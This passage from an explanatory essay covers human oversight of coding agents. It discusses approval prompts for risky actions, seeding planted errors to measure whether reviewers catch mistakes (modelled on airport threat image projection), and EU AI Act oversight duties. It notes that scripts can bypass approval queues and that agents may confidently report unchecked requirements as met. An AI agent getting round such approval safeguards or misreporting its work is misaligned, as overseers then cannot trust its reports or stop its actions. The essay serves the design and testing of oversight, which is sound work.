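Later the agent tries to run the deletion, and the person on duty sees: "Delete 4,210 accounts from the live database. Expected: about 400. Last backup: nine days ago." The message describes what the command would do instead of just showing it. It should also look different from routine messages, so that habituation to those doesn't spread to it. This agent waits for an answer while the other 19 carry on.

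The team has to choose which actions deserve this treatment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review of the systems around coding models, recommends deciding separately for each type of action. Jarmak's own agents may restart a service without asking, but they need confirmation every time they delete a branch or overwrite a project's shared history. Hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. Jarmak offers this policy as an example and has not measured whether it prevents harm.

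A high approval rate isn't a good enough reason to stop asking for approval. A developer might approve every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting which database it will run on. The approval rate would be 100%, yet the agent would have queried the wrong database every time without the correction. The team should therefore record what people change as well as what they refuse.

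The team also has to make sure that refusing an action stops it. Jarmak found that scripts could bypass an approval queue because components were missing. Another safeguard was supposed to block code changes until there was a reproducible failure, but it stopped working when a program it needed was missing. The team can look for such faults in an isolated copy of its system by refusing one test action, leaving another unanswered, and trying a third with a component the safeguard needs removed, then checking that none of the test actions ran.

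When the work is finished, the pull request has a short list at the top:

- **Required:** keep accounts with unpaid invoices. No check of this found in the log.
- **Assumed:** an account is unused if nobody has logged in, even if it still receives automatic orders.
- **Not found:** login records for the mobile app.
- **Counted from the log:** accounts deleted, 396; test runs, 0.

The agent lists its assumptions and what it couldn't find, and a counting program supplies the numbers. A requirement gets a green tick only if the log contains a check that supports it, however confidently the agent reports having met it. Leaving out unsupported ticks might restore some useful doubt, but nobody has tested this.

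The list could also label the code as written by an agent. Jarmak describes a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and others in which 28 developers were bad at recognizing machine-generated code. When told where the code came from, the developers searched and checked more and repaired it better, though their mental workload rose. The eye-tracking study of labelled code found no such gain in thoroughness. On this team the label would appear on every change, so developers would probably soon stop noticing it.

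Each claim links to the relevant part of the log, which the agent can't edit. These links need some maintenance because developers often combine several changes into one before merging them, which can separate the code from the record of how the agent made it. Logs can also contain passwords and customer data, so the team has to limit who can read them and decide when to delete them, even though deleting a log breaks every link to it.

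### Planting errors, as airports do

Waiting for real errors would be a slow way for the team to find out whether this display works. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 have a defect. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defective items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, because real bombs are extremely rare. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

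Airports typically add fake threat images to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't respond to a fake in time gets a message saying they missed it, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

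The fake threats measure detection, but they also make threats less rare and give screeners regular feedback. That combination helped people find rare targets in the laboratory.

Buser and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. A screener whose score on the fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a team that catches 60% of its seeded errors may catch less than 60% of its real ones.

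The coding team could adapt the method like this:

1. Someone who doesn't review the agents' work collects mistakes from past runs and writes new versions of them, such as a deleted test or a bill that ignores refunds.
2. Software picks about 2% of finished tasks at random and plants one of these errors in a copy of the agent's work. With 160 tasks in an eight-hour day, this is about three a day.
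3. The system prevents the copy from being merged or run on live data, whatever the developer decides. For interruptions, the prompt describes a dangerous command but approving it does nothing, as in the experiment that swapped one into a coding session.
4. The developer reviews the copy as usual. The software records the decision, the reason, the time, and which parts of the log the developer opened.
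5. The developer immediately learns that the error was planted and whether they caught it. They then review the original work, which may contain a real error too.
6. The team retires each planted error after a few uses.

Developers should know that the team plants errors, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. They also propose testing the agents, for example by asking one to summarize a deliberately deleted file. This would show whether "not found" appears in the list when it should.

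### When people learn the fakes

Screeners may learn to spot fakes instead of threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something no smuggler would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images in which the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, and 8% of those in which it had added the weapon to a bag.

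Repetition can also make fakes easier to recognize. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more fakes as the years passed. They may have become better at the job or remembered the pictures, and the data don't show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year.

Developers could recognize seeded errors in code by an odd timestamp, an unfamiliar writing style or mistakes that are cruder than the agents' own. The team can check for this by comparing how often developers catch new seeded errors and ones it has used before. If they catch 70% of the old ones and 30% of the new ones, the lower figure is the better guide to real work. A colleague could also occasionally plant an error by hand, outside the usual system, as a covert test.

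### How many seeded errors are enough

Twenty seeded errors can show whether the team's detection rate is closer to 15% or 50%. The team would catch three on average at the lower rate and ten at the higher one. If it treats seven or more catches as a sign of the higher rate, it would be wrong about 2% of the time when the true rate is 15%, and about 6% of the time when it is 50%. At three seeded errors a day, the test would take less than two weeks.

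Comparing two displays takes more, because both detection rates are uncertain. For a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding a real one, the usual formula for the number of errors per display is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p is their average. For 15% and 50%, n is about 27, so the team needs 54 errors, or a little over three weeks of testing. For 50% and 60%, n is about 390, which would take about a year. A small team can therefore detect a big difference between displays, but not a slight one.

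The formula assumes that the cases are independent. The team learns less from showing six errors to each of five developers than from showing one error to each of 30, because one very careful developer could raise the whole result. Each developer should therefore use both displays, in random order.

Scoring individual developers is much harder. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of screeners' scores, meaning the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test of a certain length has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

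kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For example, if 50 fakes give a reliability of 0.54, then 100 give 0.70 and 200 give 0.82. The airport data matched this formula well. It took about 100 fakes per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Scores that affect a person's job should reach at least 0.8. As screeners improved and their scores became more alike, reaching 0.7 took 189 fakes.

On the coding team, each developer would see about two seeded errors every three working days, so seeing 100 would take more than seven months. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores. The coding team wouldn't have enough data to do this fairly, and developers who expected it would have a reason to search for the seeded errors. The team should use the results to judge the display and the workload.

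### What to publish

A company that sells or uses such a display should publish at least five measures:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Opening rate | Share of results for which the developer opened the log before deciding |
| Detection rate | Share of seeded errors the developer rejected for the right reason, by type of error |
| Time to notice | Share of seeded errors the developer reported within one, five and ten minutes of seeing the result |
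| False alarms | Share of sound results the developer sent back |
| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence in faulty work the developer approved, compared with sound work they approved |

Averaging the time to notice would be misleading because it would leave out errors that nobody noticed. The reason for a rejection matters because a developer might reject a change because of a badly named variable and never see the error planted in it. Similarly, Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms in airport screening because screeners reject many bags that contain no fakes for other good reasons, such as too much liquid.

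False alarms can change which display is better. Suppose that 8 of the day's 160 results contain a real error. With the old display, developers catch 15% of the errors and wrongly send back 2% of the sound work. With the new one, they catch 50% and wrongly send back 10%, which means they catch about three more errors a day but also send back about 12 more sound results. That is worthwhile if an error takes a week to repair, but not if it takes ten minutes.

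Zhu and Cai would also measure mental workload, the quality of people's interventions, and whether the system recovers afterward. Recovery should be reported separately because, as with the programmers' silent defects, noticing an error doesn't guarantee a repair.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs and overseers, but they apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that sorts job applicants is probably high-risk, while one that writes ordinary business software probably isn't.

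Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system while it is in use (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article doesn't specify how to display them.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The system must let them understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also covers automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not achieve much, because knowing the risks wasn't associated with closer review among the surveyed users of coding agents.

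According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

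These duties don't apply yet. Under an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, they start on December 2, 2027, for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028, for systems that are part of products regulated under Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

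None of the three articles sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to test overseers with known errors. A company could keep perfect logs, train its staff and install a stop button, and still not know whether anyone catches mistakes. The same amendment says that the Act's separate duty to support staff knowledge of AI doesn't require companies to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

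The detailed guidance could still include a detection test. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the duties were postponed partly so that companies would first have the necessary standards and guidelines. The EU already uses such a test in aviation, where it requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the projected threats.

### Duties that people cannot perform

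A policy can require oversight that people can't carry out. In 2022, Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use automated systems. According to Jarmak, Green concluded that people generally can't perform the functions these policies give them. For example, if a rule required one person to review every action of the 20 coding agents, that person would have three seconds per action.

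Green argues that an institution that wants to automate a decision should first justify using automation at all, then show that its reviewers can do what it asks of them. Otherwise, as Jarmak argues, a reviewer's name on a decision makes it look legitimate without making it safer, and the blame falls on the person with the least control.

This criticism may apply less to code than to many government decisions, because a programmer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the merge, while an official reviewing a benefits decision may be able to do none of these. But the programmers who missed most of the silent defects could also inspect and test the code.

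The coding team could use its seeded errors to meet Green's burden of proof. If developers using the new display catch only 15% of the serious errors, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. It could run fewer agents, give each review more time or add automatic tests, and then measure the detection rate again.
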